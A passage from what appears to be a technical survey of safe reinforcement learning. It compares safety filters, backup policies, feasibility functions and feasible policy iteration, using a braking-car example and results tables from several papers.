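The theorem assumes that every episode starts in X\*, that the rewards are bounded, and that neither the dynamics nor the rewards change over time. It also assumes that a perfect filter is available. This assumption is the hardest to meet, because building such a filter requires knowing X\*. If the filter uses a smaller invariant set instead, the same argument shows only that the policy can approach the best return among policies that never leave that smaller set.

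#### Filters with a learned safe set

Oh and colleagues tested filtered training on a simulated wheeled robot with two tasks, one to reach a goal among pillars and one to circle quickly inside a square wall. The robot's observations had 72 and 40 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so they used RL to learn both an approximation of the reachability function and a fallback policy. They then built two filters:

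- The value-based filter consults the learned function and switches to the fallback policy when the function indicates danger.
- The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It accepts the action if the robot reaches a known safe state, which here means coming to a stop.

The robot still violated its constraints during training with the value-based filter, though less often than with two unfiltered methods. With the rollout-based filter, it had no violations in five training runs on each task. Returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

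These results support filtered training, but they test the theorem only loosely, because neither filter was perfect. The value-based filter sometimes let unsafe actions through. The rollout-based filter was safe because it checked a complete escape in the simulator, but it rejected any action after which its fallback policy would fail, even if a better policy would have succeeded.

For filters in general, overestimating the safe set is more dangerous than underestimating it. A set that is too small makes the filter brake earlier than necessary, but one that is too large may let the car into a state from which no action can prevent a collision. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s must be at least 5.5 m from an obstacle to stop in time, but a learned function puts this limit at 5.4 m. The filter could then let the car reach 5.4 m at that speed, and it would hit the obstacle even under full braking.

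The same can happen if the physics changes. Oh and colleagues note that engineers can reuse one filter for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. If a wet road halves the car's braking to 5 m/s², the limit at 10 m/s moves from 5.5 m to 10.5 m, and a filter computed for a dry road will intervene too late.

### Restricting the available actions

A filter has to check every action while the system runs. Two papers from 2026 try to make the check unnecessary by giving the policy only actions that are safe in any order. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), the policy picks one controller from a fixed library at each decision, and that controller flies a quadcopter until the next decision. If every controller keeps the system in the same set, so does every policy that chooses among them, even one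 that chooses at random.

It is hard to ensure that the set is the same for every controller. In that paper's proof, each controller has its own *Lyapunov function*, a measure of the tracking error that falls whenever the error is large, and therefore its own invariant set. The proof covers a policy that picks one controller and keeps it, but not one that switches, because a state inside one controller's set may lie outside another's. Even so, none of the simulated flights ended unsafely.

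The group's later paper, *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), closes this gap. Its 81 controllers share one Lyapunov function, V. On the boundary of the set where V is at most some value ρ, V does not increase under any of the controllers, so the system cannot leave the set, whatever sequence of controllers is chosen. The guarantee covers bounds on tracking error and assumes an exact model and motors that never reach their limits.

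The vehicle never left the set in 700 simulated flights, which started at 5–90% of the boundary value and included some with randomly chosen controllers. The policy trained within the class had a hover error of 1.09 cm, 18% lower than the 1.33 cm of a single fixed controller.

Tsai and colleagues also trained a policy on a library of 81 controllers. Each controller was stable, but their calculation found no quadratic Lyapunov function shared by all 81. The policy flew safely under normal conditions, but with a sensing delay of 60 ms it was safe in only 2% of runs, while the policy with the certified library was safe in all of them. With a delay of 100 ms, no policy was safe. The 60 ms result does not show that the certificate caused the difference, because the certificate does not cover delays and the uncertified library also included more aggressive controllers, which delay may affect more.

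The method also gives up a good deal of freedom, as the braking car shows. If the policy must brake at between 5 and 10 m/s², every choice is safe for a car 10.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s. If the policy may also coast, every sequence of choices is safe only when the car is parked, because a moving car that keeps coasting will hit the obstacle. A filter, unlike a fixed list of actions, can allow coasting at 50 m and forbid it at 6 m. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a single shared function is conservative, and describe this as a tradeoff for a guarantee that holds for every policy.

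### Backup policies

For systems with many state variables, a practical way to get a large safe set is to start from a small one and use a *backup policy* to reach it. The *backup set* contains the states from which the backup policy brings the system into the small set within a time T without violating the constraint on the way. Membership is easy to check by simulating the backup policy from the state, so no grid is needed. The rollout-based filter of Oh and colleagues works on the same principle.

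The backup set depends on both the policy and the time allowed. For the car, let the small set be the states in which the car is parked. If the backup policy brakes fully and has one second, the backup set at 10 m/s begins at 5.5 m, as X\* does. If the policy brakes at 5 m/s², it needs two seconds to stop from that speed. With two seconds, the backup set begins at 10.5 m. With only one second, it contains no states at 10 m/s.

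Yun and colleagues train the backup policy with RL. The policy earns βᴺ, with β slightly below 1, if it reaches the small set safely in N steps, and nothing if it fails, so it learns to arrive safely and, where it can, quickly. They do not need to prove that the learned policy works everywhere, because the backup set includes only states from which the policy succeeds in simulation. A poor policy makes the backup set smaller but not unsafe. The method requires an exact model, a starting state in the backup set, and a proof that the small set is invariant under its own simple controller.

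They then train a second network to perform the task. A final layer simulates the backup policy from the current state to derive barrier conditions, then replaces each of the network's actions with the nearest one that satisfies them. In 10,000 test episodes on each of the two tasks, the complete system never violated a constraint. *Model predictive shielding*, an older method that also simulates a learned recovery policy but switches abruptly between controllers, violated the unicycle's constraints in 2.2% of episodes.

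The task network had not learned to be safe without the final layer. When Yun and colleagues removed that layer from their best quadcopter policy, the vehicle rose above the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes. With the layer in place, even a network trained without any safety constraint kept the vehicle below the ceiling every time, although its tracking errors were larger. Training through the layer reduced those errors by 41–45%.

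#### How much of the largest safe set a backup policy covers

For the unicycle, Yun and colleagues could compare the learned backup set with X\*. They trained a new backup policy with a three-second horizon and computed X\* numerically by reachability analysis. On a grid of 256 × 241 lateral positions and headings, the backup set contained 98.18% of the points that were safe according to the reachability analysis.

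That result is strong, but it covers only a small system with three state variables at a single speed, 5 m/s. In the main unicycle experiments, which used a one-second horizon, the learned backup policy could rescue the vehicle from 33% of the states tested, compared with 23% for a hand-designed policy. These percentages are not comparable with the 98.18% because they are shares of all the states in a chosen region, and some of those states may be unrecoverable under any policy.

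The backup policy thus makes the analysis depend on a particular policy, when it was supposed to depend only on the state. A car at 8 m and 10 m/s is in X\*, but a filter whose backup policy brakes at 5 m/s² cannot guarantee the car's safety. Such a filter protects only the states that its backup policy can keep safe, and this region may be much smaller than the one physics allows.

In high dimensions, the difference is hard even to measure. The learned backup policy for the quadcopter reached safety within two seconds from 84% of the sampled states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. Just below the ceiling, the figures were 69.3% and 35.5%. Yun and colleagues could not compare these results with X\* because a ten-dimensional grid is too large to compute. A better backup policy, or the same one with more time, might therefore have reached safety from some of the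 remaining 16% of states.

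## The view that feasibility belongs to the trained policy

A backup policy protects a car only in states from which that policy can keep the car safe, and many safe RL researchers apply the same reasoning to the trained policy. The trained policy chooses the actions, so whether the car crashes depends on that policy. These researchers therefore want to know X(π), the trained policy's own feasible region.

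From 10 m/s, the policy that always brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10.5 m to stop, whereas full braking needs 5.5 m. The two stopping distances are 2.75 m and 1.5 m at 5 m/s, and 41 m and 21 m at 20 m/s. A car that starts between these two distances crashes under the policy, though full braking would have stopped it in time.

Knowing that a solution exists doesn't help if the network fails to find it, as the unfiltered networks that Clement and colleagues tested sometimes did.

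One objection is that X(π) belongs to a single version of the network. Further training changes it, while X\* stays the same as long as the car and the road do. X(π) also doesn't show whether a better policy exists. For this reason, Yang and colleagues require X(π) to cover all of X\*, and they show that reward is another reason for this requirement. Enlarging a region never lowers the best reward a policy can earn while staying inside it, because every policy that was allowed before is still allowed.

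### Budgets on expected cost

Researchers in safe RL have more often put a limit on the average total cost. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each step has a cost as well as a reward, for instance 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit η. The expectation is over starting states and any randomness in the policy or the dynamics.

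Suppose the policy that brakes at 5 m/s² starts each run at 10 m/s, from one of 100 equally likely distances. One distance is 10.4 m, and the others are all at least 10.5 m. The car crashes only from 10.4 m. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the expected cost is 0.01 per run, so the policy meets a budget of 0.01. But the 10.4 m start is still outside the policy's feasible region, because the car always crashes from there, whatever happens from the other 99 distances. Discounting makes the budget easier to meet. The crash comes after 19 steps, so with γ = 0.99 it counts as 0.83, and the expected cost falls to 0.0083.

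*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* objects that a vehicle must keep its distance at every moment, not on average over a trip. It adds that choosing η takes engineering intuition and that the right value differs between tasks. Hao and colleagues point out that as violations become rare during training, the cost signal becomes sparse, so the policy has less to learn from.

A budget of exactly zero removes much of the difference. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if the policy is safe from every start that has a positive probability. However, if even one of these starts is outside X\*, such as 5.0 m at 10 m/s, no policy can meet the budget. Starts that never occur in training don't affect whether the policy meets it.

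Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the budget formulation is simple and scales well. It also remains informative when some risk is unavoidable. For policies that choose actions at random, *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes a state in the feasible region only if every state that the policy could reach from it with non-zero probability satisfies the constraint. If a policy draws its braking at random from between 0 and 10 m/s², its feasible region contains only states in which the car is parked, because from any other state it could draw too little braking for too long. From 100 m at 10 m/s, the chance of this is negligible, and so is the expected cost, but the state is still outside the region.

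### Three functions that mark a policy's region

Infinitely many constraints cannot be checked one at a time, so a feasibility function replaces them with a single number for each state, F(x), which is at most zero exactly when x lies in X(π). The three functions below are defined for a fixed policy and deterministic dynamics. Here x′ is the next state under the policy, and c(x) is 1 if h(x) is above zero and 0 otherwise.

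The *summed violation cost* is the discounted total of all violations from now on, c(x(0)) + γc(x(1)) + γ²c(x(2)) + …, with γ below 1. It satisfies

F(x) = c(x) + γF(x′).

No term is negative, so the sum is zero exactly when every c is zero, meaning the policy never violates the constraint.

The *worst future constraint value* is the highest value that h reaches along the trajectory. It satisfies

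F(x) = max{ h(x), F(x′) }.

The highest value is at most zero exactly when every value is at most zero. This is the reachability equation for X\*, but with the policy's own action instead of the best one.

The *constraint decay function* is γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. If there is never a violation, it is 0. It satisfies

F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γF(x′).

The function equals 1 at a violation. At any other state, it equals γ times its value at the next state, because the violation is one step closer from there. Since γ^N is positive for every finite N, the function is zero if and only if no violation ever occurs.

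Suppose the car is 0.4 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s, the policy brakes at 5 m/s², and γ is 0.9. The car needs 0.5 m to stop under this policy, though it would need only 0.3 m under full braking. The equations let the car pass through the obstacle, so it stops 0.1 m beyond it.

| Step | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Summed cost | Worst value | γ^N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 7.29 | 0.10 | 0.729 |
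| 1 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 8.10 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 4 and later | −0.10 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 1 |

The recursions compute the table from the bottom row up. Once the car is at rest beyond the obstacle, it violates the constraint at every step, so the summed cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, the worst value is 0.10 and the decay function is 1. At step 2 the car has not yet hit the obstacle, so c is 0 and the summed cost is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The worst value is the larger of −0.05 and 0.10, which is 0.10, and the decay function is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. All three functions are positive at step 0, so the start is outside the policy's region. From 0.6 m, the same policy would stop 0.1 m short of the obstacle, and the summed cost would be 0, the worst value −0.10 and the decay function 0.

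Only the worst value measures how much room was left, since the other two functions are zero throughout the region, whether the car stops with a centimetre or a kilometre to spare. But their recursions are easier to solve. Each has only one solution, and applying the recursion repeatedly converges to it from any initial guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

The recursion for the worst value has other solutions, so *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains its network on a discounted version,

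F(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{ h(x), F(x′) }.

This version has a single solution, but the solution can have the wrong sign. With γ = 0.9, a car at 0.65 m and 2.5 m/s gets a value of about −0.06, which marks it as safe. One step later it is at 0.4 m and 2 m/s, the state in the first row of the table, and it later crashes. A γ closer to 1 makes such mistakes less likely.

### Feasible policy iteration

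A feasibility function shows where the current policy is safe, and it can also guide the next update. Yang and colleagues combined the two uses in *feasible policy iteration*, which repeats three steps:

1. Compute V(x), the discounted reward that the current policy π collects from each state.
2. Compute F(x), which gives the region X(π).
3. Update the policy. In each state inside X(π), choose the action with the highest r(x, u) + γV(x′) among those whose next state is also in X(π). In each state outside it, choose the action with the lowest F(x′).

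The algorithm thus optimizes for reward inside the region, under the constraint that no existing safety is lost, and optimizes only to reduce risk outside it.

Suppose the first policy brakes at 5 m/s² and the algorithm can choose between coasting, braking at 5 m/s² and braking at 10 m/s². At 12 m and 10 m/s, it may coast, because the car would still be in the first policy's feasible region at 11 m. At 10.5 m and the same speed, it has to brake. At 10 m, the first policy would crash, but one step of full braking brings the car to 9 m and 9 m/s, where the first policy needs only 8.55 m to stop. F is zero there, so the new policy brakes fully, and its feasible region includes the state at 10 m and 10 m/s.

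By this argument, the limit at 10 m/s is at most 9.55 m after one update, 8.7 m after two and 6.75 m after five. After ten updates it is 5.5 m, the limit of X\*. At worst, the region grows like the sets that engineers build outwards from the parked cars, except that the first set contains the states the initial policy can already handle.

#### Why the old region stays safe

Let π′ be the policy after the update, and take any state in X(π).

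1. The update always has an action to choose. The old policy's action keeps the system in X(π), because X(π) is forward-invariant under π.
2. Whichever action the update chooses, the next state is in X(π). The same holds at that state and at every later one, so the system never leaves X(π) under π′.
3. Every state in X(π) satisfies the constraint.

The new policy is therefore safe forever from every state in the old region, so X(π) is contained in X(π′). The first step of the proof uses the old policy as the fallback, just as MPC uses the shifted sequence.

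The new policy's total reward is also at least as high as the old policy's from every state in the old region. In each of these states, taking the new policy's action once and then following the old policy earns at least as much as following the old policy throughout. Making the same replacement at each later state turns the old policy into the new one without lowering the total reward.

Yang and colleagues also prove that F never rises in any state, and that each iteration reduces its largest distance from the best achievable function to at most γ times the previous value. They assume finitely many states and actions, deterministic dynamics and exact values of V and F. The update must also be free to choose the action in each state separately.

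This guarantee addresses weaknesses in two older families of methods. Lagrangian methods add the constraint to the objective with an adjustable weight. In theory, the final policy satisfies the constraint, but this isn't guaranteed for intermediate policies, whose safety and reward often oscillate. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) imposes the full constraint at every update. Early in training, there may be no nearby policy that satisfies it, in which case CPO temporarily ignores reward and only reduces violations. Feasible policy iteration only requires each update to preserve the policy's existing feasible region, which is always possible.

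#### From tables to neural networks

With continuous states, neural networks have to replace the tables, and the proof no longer applies. Changing a network's weights to improve its action in one state also changes its actions in other states, and the learned F contains errors.

The neural version by Yang and colleagues builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, and trains a network to learn the decay function. Such a network rarely outputs exactly zero, so they treat values below 0.1 as safe. Inside the region, a logarithmic penalty grows without limit as an action's risk approaches 0.1.

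They use γ = 0.99 for the continuous tasks, and 0.99^N falls below 0.1 when N exceeds 229, so even with a perfect network, the threshold would count a violation 230 steps away as no violation. They argue that this is acceptable if a system that can avoid violations for a finite number of steps can avoid them forever. That assumption is reasonable for a braking car, which either stops or crashes within a few seconds, but harder to defend for a slow process such as a motor that gradually overheats.

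### How well the method worked

Yang and colleagues tested feasible policy iteration on four grid worlds, four control problems and four robot navigation tasks. In the grid worlds, which allow exact tables, it quickly reached zero violations and the best return. A Lagrangian version of the same learning algorithm converged more slowly and oscillated. The tabular method can rule out an action as soon as its estimated risk is too high, whereas the Lagrangian method rules it out only when the weight on the constraint is large enough to outweigh the reward.

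The control problems were following another car, keeping a vehicle in its lane, balancing a pendulum and flying a quadrotor around a circle. Yang and colleagues started each policy from a grid of states in X\* and compared it with an MPC controller with a long enough horizon to make it close to optimal. The table shows the share of runs with a violation, averaged over three training runs, with the return in brackets. Returns are scaled so that MPC scores 0 and a random policy scores −1.

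| Method | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible policy iteration | 0% (−0.01) | 0% (−0.25) | 0% (−0.10) | 0% (−0.03) |
| CPO | 4.2% (0.17) | 100% (−17.56) | 0% (−0.04) | 0% (−0.06) |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 0% (−0.20) | 0% (−0.22) | 0% (−0.59) | 8.9% (−5.81) |
| SAC, barrier function | 4.2% (−0.07) | 0% (−3.84) | 8.7% (−1.34) | 31.1% (−28.43) |
| MPC without the constraint | 20.8% (0.49) | 43.5% (0.17) | 17.4% (1.14) | 100% (0.03) |

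Feasible policy iteration was the only learning method with no violations on any of the four tasks. A fifth method, a Lagrangian version of the standard algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO), had violations on all of them. The controller in the last row ignored the constraints and often broke them, which confirms that they mattered. Feasible policy iteration did not always have the highest return. CPO was equally safe on the pendulum and had a better return, and Lagrangian SAC had a very slightly better return on lane keeping.

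The zeros are limited evidence because the grids were probably small. The percentages are consistent with about 24 starting states for car following, 23 each for lane keeping and the pendulum, and 15 for the quadrotor. A policy could pass the test from all of these states and still fail from states between them. Yang and colleagues also plotted the learned regions at several points in training. On all four tasks, the regions gradually grew toward X\*, as the theory predicts for exact tables.

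On the navigation tasks, where a robot had to move itself or a box to a goal while avoiding hazards, violations were close to zero, but some still occurred. In later tests on 14 tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, Yang and colleagues also saw bursts of violations with plain feasible policy iteration, even at the end of training. They attribute these bursts to errors in the learned feasibility function.

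A region can also be safe but of little use. A policy that leaves a car parked a kilometre from its destination never breaks the constraint. *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore narrows the region to states from which the policy also reaches a goal. Its function is positive if the system reaches the goal before any violation, negative if a violation comes first, and zero if neither ever happens. The update has the same form as before. Inside the region, it increases reward without leaving, and outside, it tries to reach the goal safely.

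### Learning with a reachability constraint

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* came out in 2022, a year before feasible policy iteration. Earlier work had used RL to approximate the optimal reachability function, but a policy that minimises this function is optimised only for safety. In the car example, full braking would always be optimal for such a policy. The 2022 method instead learns one policy for both reward and safety, and computes that policy's worst future constraint value.

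Training maximises reward subject to F(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state in X\*. Each state has its own constraint, so a single Lagrangian weight is not enough, and a second network learns one for each state. If a starting state is outside X\*, no policy can satisfy its constraint, so its weight rises towards a large upper limit and training mainly reduces the violation there. Training therefore doesn't require X\* in advance.

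If the starting states cover X\*, any policy that meets all the constraints has X\* as its feasible region by definition, because it is safe from every state that any policy could make safe. The convergence theorem is weaker than the one for feasible policy iteration. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and requires the value functions to be updated fastest, the policy more slowly and the weights slowest. It guarantees convergence to a locally optimal policy, but not that each intermediate policy keeps the safe region of the previous one.

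The experiments began with a double integrator, a moving point that the controller can only accelerate or decelerate. On this system, the learned region closely matched the largest safe set from a numerical reachability solver. An MPC controller with barrier-function constraints had a smaller region.

In the second task, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while staying between altitudes of 0.5 and 1.5, which put part of the circle out of bounds. Across five training runs, the method learned to avoid violations and tracked the permitted part of the circle almost optimally. A policy with a barrier-function constraint was also safe, but it only flew back and forth horizontally, because its hand-designed barrier function classed every state with vertical motion as unsafe. Lagrangian and penalty methods earned higher returns by leaving the permitted range.

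On Safety-Gym navigation tasks, where the policy received 76 or 112 sensor readings instead of the full state, the method had the fewest constraint violations, and its return was comparable to or better than that of the barrier-function methods. It still violated constraints early in training because it explored the edge of the feasible region. The paper acknowledges this limitation and claims safety only after training has converged. Violations during training may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real car.

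### Reducing risk and raising reward in one update

In the cone-constrained method of Hao and colleagues, each update is meant to improve safety and reward together. They extend the decay function by replacing c, which is either 0 or 1, with a number s between 0 and 1 that grows with the size of the violation:

F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x)) F(x′).

Overshooting by a metre then counts for more than overshooting by a centimetre, which gives the network more to learn from. The function is still zero exactly on the feasible region, because any violation adds a positive term that later terms cannot cancel. The smooth approximation of the violation used in practice is slightly positive even in acceptable states, so this method also needs a small threshold above zero.

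The algorithm computes two directions for changing the policy's parameters, one that raises the expected reward fastest and one that lowers the average risk fastest. If the angle between them is more than 90°, a step along either one would make the other objective worse. The algorithm then removes from each direction the part that opposes the other and adds the results with positive weights.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, the reward direction is (1, 0) and the risk direction is (−1, 1). Their plain sum is (0, 1), which doesn't improve reward. After the correction, the two directions are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The weights depend on the lengths of the original directions and are 0.59 and 0.41 here, so the update is approximately (0.29, 0.71), which improves both objectives.

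Hao and colleagues prove that every update made during such a conflict raises the expected reward and lowers the average risk if the gradients are exact, both objectives are smooth and the step is small enough. The maximum step size does not depend on how severe the conflict is.

But the risk in this theorem is an average over starting states, so it has the same weakness as a cost budget. Suppose two starting states are equally likely, and an update changes their risks from 0.20 and 0 to 0.05 each. The average risk falls from 0.10 to 0.05, but the second state leaves the feasible region. Feasible policy iteration, at least in its exact form, rules out this outcome. Another theorem guarantees that, within a finite number of updates, the average risk comes close to the lowest value the policy class allows, but that value need not be zero.

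#### Results on braking and navigation

In the braking experiment, Hao and colleagues measured each policy's optimality gap, the percentage by which its cost exceeded the optimal cost from the same start. The cost penalised hard braking, abrupt changes in braking, and speed. Two policies stopped in time from all 15 starts. The mean gap was 1.05% for their cone-constrained policy and 39.44% for the one trained with CPO. In an additional evaluation, the cone-constrained policy again always stopped in time, with a mean gap of 1.42% and a worst gap of 4.90%.

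The learned boundary followed the full-braking boundary over most of the state space, but it was less accurate in areas the policy had rarely visited during training. This is good evidence that a trained policy can be safe without braking far too early. However, the task has only two state variables and an obvious safest action, so the result is weak evidence about harder systems.

On four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the method reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The table gives average violation rates over the last 10% of training, with returns in brackets, for five runs per method. *Feasible region iteration* is an earlier method based on the decay function. PCRPO also adjusts conflicting directions but gives them fixed equal weights.

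| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone-constrained | 4.91% (23.7) | 0.48% (28.6) | 0.30% (25.1) | 4.49% (13.9) |
| Feasible region iteration | 4.78% (18.1) | 6.56% (30.7) | 8.29% (10.1) | 83.55% (25.9) |
| PCRPO | 42.79% (22.0) | 11.88% (24.9) | 16.82% (8.8) | 6.62% (15.2) |
| CPO | 50.17% (22.4) | 46.89% (12.7) | 4.79% (25.7) | 26.12% (17.7) |

The cone-constrained method had the lowest violation rate on three of the tasks and almost the lowest on the fourth. On RacecarGoal, this came with a lower return than the other three methods in the table achieved. A violation rate of 0.30% would satisfy many cost budgets, but any rate above zero means that the policy was unsafe from at least one of its starting states.

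Under the formal definition that Hao and colleagues use, a policy is feasible if it is safe from at least one state, so all five braking policies are feasible, including the three that crashed. But when Hao and colleagues report that their policy "stays feasible" in emergency braking, they mean that it stopped in time from all 15 starts, which is a much stronger claim. Readers who apply the formal definition to that result would learn almost nothing about the policy's safety.

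## The view that state, constraint and policy must be separated

Whether a car at 8 m and 10 m/s is feasible depends on three things: the state, the constraint the designer put in the problem, and the policy that drives the car. Yang and colleagues argue in their tutorial that feasibility analysis in MPC treats these together, as a property of the problem. That works for MPC because the controller always applies a solution to its problem. A half-trained network may not apply a solution, so the policy must also be specified in any claim about the network's safety.

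Yang, Zheng and Li, who developed feasible policy iteration, wrote the tutorial with Tomizuka and Liu, who proposed the safety index. They released the first version in April 2024 and revised it in January 2026. Yang's website lists it in the journal *Foundations and Trends in Systems and Control* under its original title, *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2026).

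### Two time domains

Yang and colleagues distinguish *real time*, which counts the car's steps on the road, from *virtual time*, which counts the steps inside the problem the designer solves. Virtual time restarts from zero at every real step. They write x(t+i) for the car's state i steps after time t, and x(i|t) for the i-th state in the problem posed at time t.

An MPC controller replans at every step, so its later predictions may be wrong even with an exact model. A trained network is a fixed policy, which always gives the same action in the same state, so an exact model predicts its behavior correctly. The two domains then differ only in their constraints.

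The real constraint, h, comes from the task and applies at every step forever. The designer chooses the design constraint, g, and can give it a different formula from h, apply it for only a few steps, or change it from one predicted step to the next. In MPC, for example, the terminal condition changes the design constraint at the last predicted step. Yang and colleagues require only that any state satisfying g at the current step also satisfy h at that step.

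In the tutorial, "infeasible" always refers to g. A policy can therefore be infeasible while the car is well clear of the obstacle. Yang and colleagues show this with a braking policy after 50 training steps. The design constraint required the next state to lie in X\*. The policy satisfied this constraint at the first step and violated it at the second, although the car was still on the right side of the obstacle. The car crashed some steps later. After 10,000 training steps, the policy satisfied the constraint throughout.

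The crash in this example came from too little training. A design constraint that is too weak can also cause a crash. More training doesn't fix that problem, because even the optimal policy for the designer's problem may be unsafe.

### Four definitions

For a given design constraint g, Yang and colleagues define feasibility in four ways:

- A state is *initially feasible* if at least one policy satisfies g from there, over all the steps that the problem covers.
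- A policy is *initially feasible in a state* if that particular policy satisfies g from there.
- A state is *endlessly feasible* if it is initially feasible and every later state is too, whichever policy the controller follows, as long as the policy chosen at each step satisfies g at that step.
- A policy is *endlessly feasible in a state* if it satisfies g there and in every later state that it leads to.

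Each definition gives a region, namely the set of states for which it holds.

Under the third definition, a state is endlessly feasible only if *every* policy that satisfies the constraint keeps the problem solvable, whereas initial feasibility requires only that *some* policy satisfies the constraint. Yang and colleagues require this because a problem usually has many solutions, and changing the reward may change which one the controller uses. In an endlessly feasible state, the car is safe whichever solution the controller picks.

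Endless feasibility is a strict requirement. If the design constraint is that d must stay at or above 0 for the next two steps, no state at 10 m/s is endlessly feasible, even a kilometre from the obstacle. This is because the constraint permits a policy that coasts until the problem has no solution, as the two-step MPC controller did. A kilometre is enough room to brake, so the state fails the requirement because the constraint is weak, not because the car is in real danger.

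### One state under three design constraints

Starting 8 m away at 10 m/s, the car stops in time with full braking but not with half braking (5 m/s²). The designer's choice of constraint doesn't affect these outcomes, but the four verdicts depend on it.

#### A constraint that is too weak

Under the two-step distance constraint, the state is initially feasible. Every policy satisfies the constraint from this state because the car covers at most 2 m in two steps. Full braking is also endlessly feasible because the car stops before the obstacle. Half braking is initially feasible but not endlessly feasible, as the following table shows.

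| Step | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Full-braking distance (m) | Can the car still stop in time? | Does the two-step problem have a solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 10.0 | 5.50 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 3.50 | 7.5 | 3.20 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 2.75 | 7.0 | 2.80 | no | yes |
| 8 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 2.10 | no | yes |
| 9 | 0.80 | 5.5 | 1.80 | no | no |

The car hits the obstacle during the eleventh step. The crash is unavoidable from step 6, but half braking satisfies the design constraint through step 8. It first violates the constraint at step 9, when no other policy can satisfy it either. Since at least one permitted policy ends this way, the state itself is not endlessly feasible.

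#### A constraint that is too strong

Suppose the designer uses a barrier function that requires d to be at least 0.5v², which is 50 m at 10 m/s. The constraint applies to the present state, which no action can change. A state with d = 8 m at that speed is therefore not initially feasible, and no policy, including full braking, is feasible in it.

But full braking would stop the car in time. At 8 m, this constraint permits a speed of at most 4 m/s, although the car could stop from about 12 m/s. The lack of a solution to the problem therefore doesn't mean that the car will crash.

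#### A constraint that matches the largest safe set

The third design constraint requires the car to have at least its full-braking distance available now and at the next step. The state at 8 m and 10 m/s satisfies this constraint. It is also endlessly feasible, because every permitted action keeps the car in X\*, which is control-invariant.

Half braking is still not endlessly feasible. At step 5 it would take the car to 2.75 m at 7 m/s, where stopping takes 2.8 m, so the policy violates the constraint. The conclusion about the state still holds, because it covers only controllers that satisfy the constraint at every step. When the violation occurs, the car can still avoid a crash, since full braking from step 5 would leave it at 2.75 m and 6.5 m/s, where it needs 2.45 m to stop. With the two-step constraint, the first warning comes four steps later, when the car is already certain to crash.

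The table shows whether the state at 8 m and 10 m/s is feasible. Each cell lists initial feasibility first, then endless feasibility.

| Design constraint | The state | Full braking | Half braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| d ≥ 0 for two steps | yes, no | yes, yes | yes, no |
| Barrier, d ≥ 0.5v² | no, no | no, no | no, no |
| Full-braking distance, now and next step | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, no |

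In RL, the design constraint may also depend on a policy. Yang and colleagues describe two versions, both based on a feasibility function such as the worst future constraint value. The first uses the feasibility function of the policy the algorithm is optimising. The state at 8 m is then initially feasible, because the algorithm could choose full braking. The second uses the feasibility function of a fixed policy, usually the one from the previous iteration, and requires the present and next states to lie in that policy's region. If the previous policy was half braking, the state at 8 m is not initially feasible, because half braking crashes from there. It can become initially feasible later in training, when the constraint is based on a better policy.

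### The braking experiments

Yang and colleagues tested their definitions on the braking car with four kinds of design constraint. The pointwise constraint requires d ≥ 0 for the next n steps. The barrier constraint requires d ≥ kv² and also limits how much of the remaining margin the car may use in one step. The safety-index constraint requires dⁿ ≥ 0.12 + kv now and at the next step, where n is an exponent rather than a number of steps. The reachability constraint requires d ≥ v²/20 at the same two steps.

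They solved each problem with both MPC and RL, and mapped the regions by running an episode from each state. The MPC controller optimised undiscounted reward over ten steps. The RL method used small neural networks and the update rule from feasible policy iteration.

#### MPC with different constraints

With pointwise constraints and short horizons, the problem had a solution in many states outside X\*, but the controller crashed from some states inside X\* because it braked too late. As the horizon grew, the initially feasible region shrank and the controller's endlessly feasible region expanded. At ten steps, both almost matched X\*.

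With the barrier constraint, the two regions coincided in the experiments for every value of k, and they grew as k fell from 0.5 to 0.05. The car braked immediately with k = 0.5 but kept its speed for a while before braking with k = 0.05. The reachability constraint doesn't limit how fast the margin shrinks, so the car could brake even later, although Yang and colleagues report the same region for both.

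The safety index worked well with an exponent of 0.5 and k = 0.23, where its region closely matched X\*. It worked badly with an exponent of 2 and k = 5, where the controller's endlessly feasible region was smaller than its initially feasible one. Yang and colleagues explain that these values violate a known design rule for the index, so nothing guarantees that the car can stay in the set.

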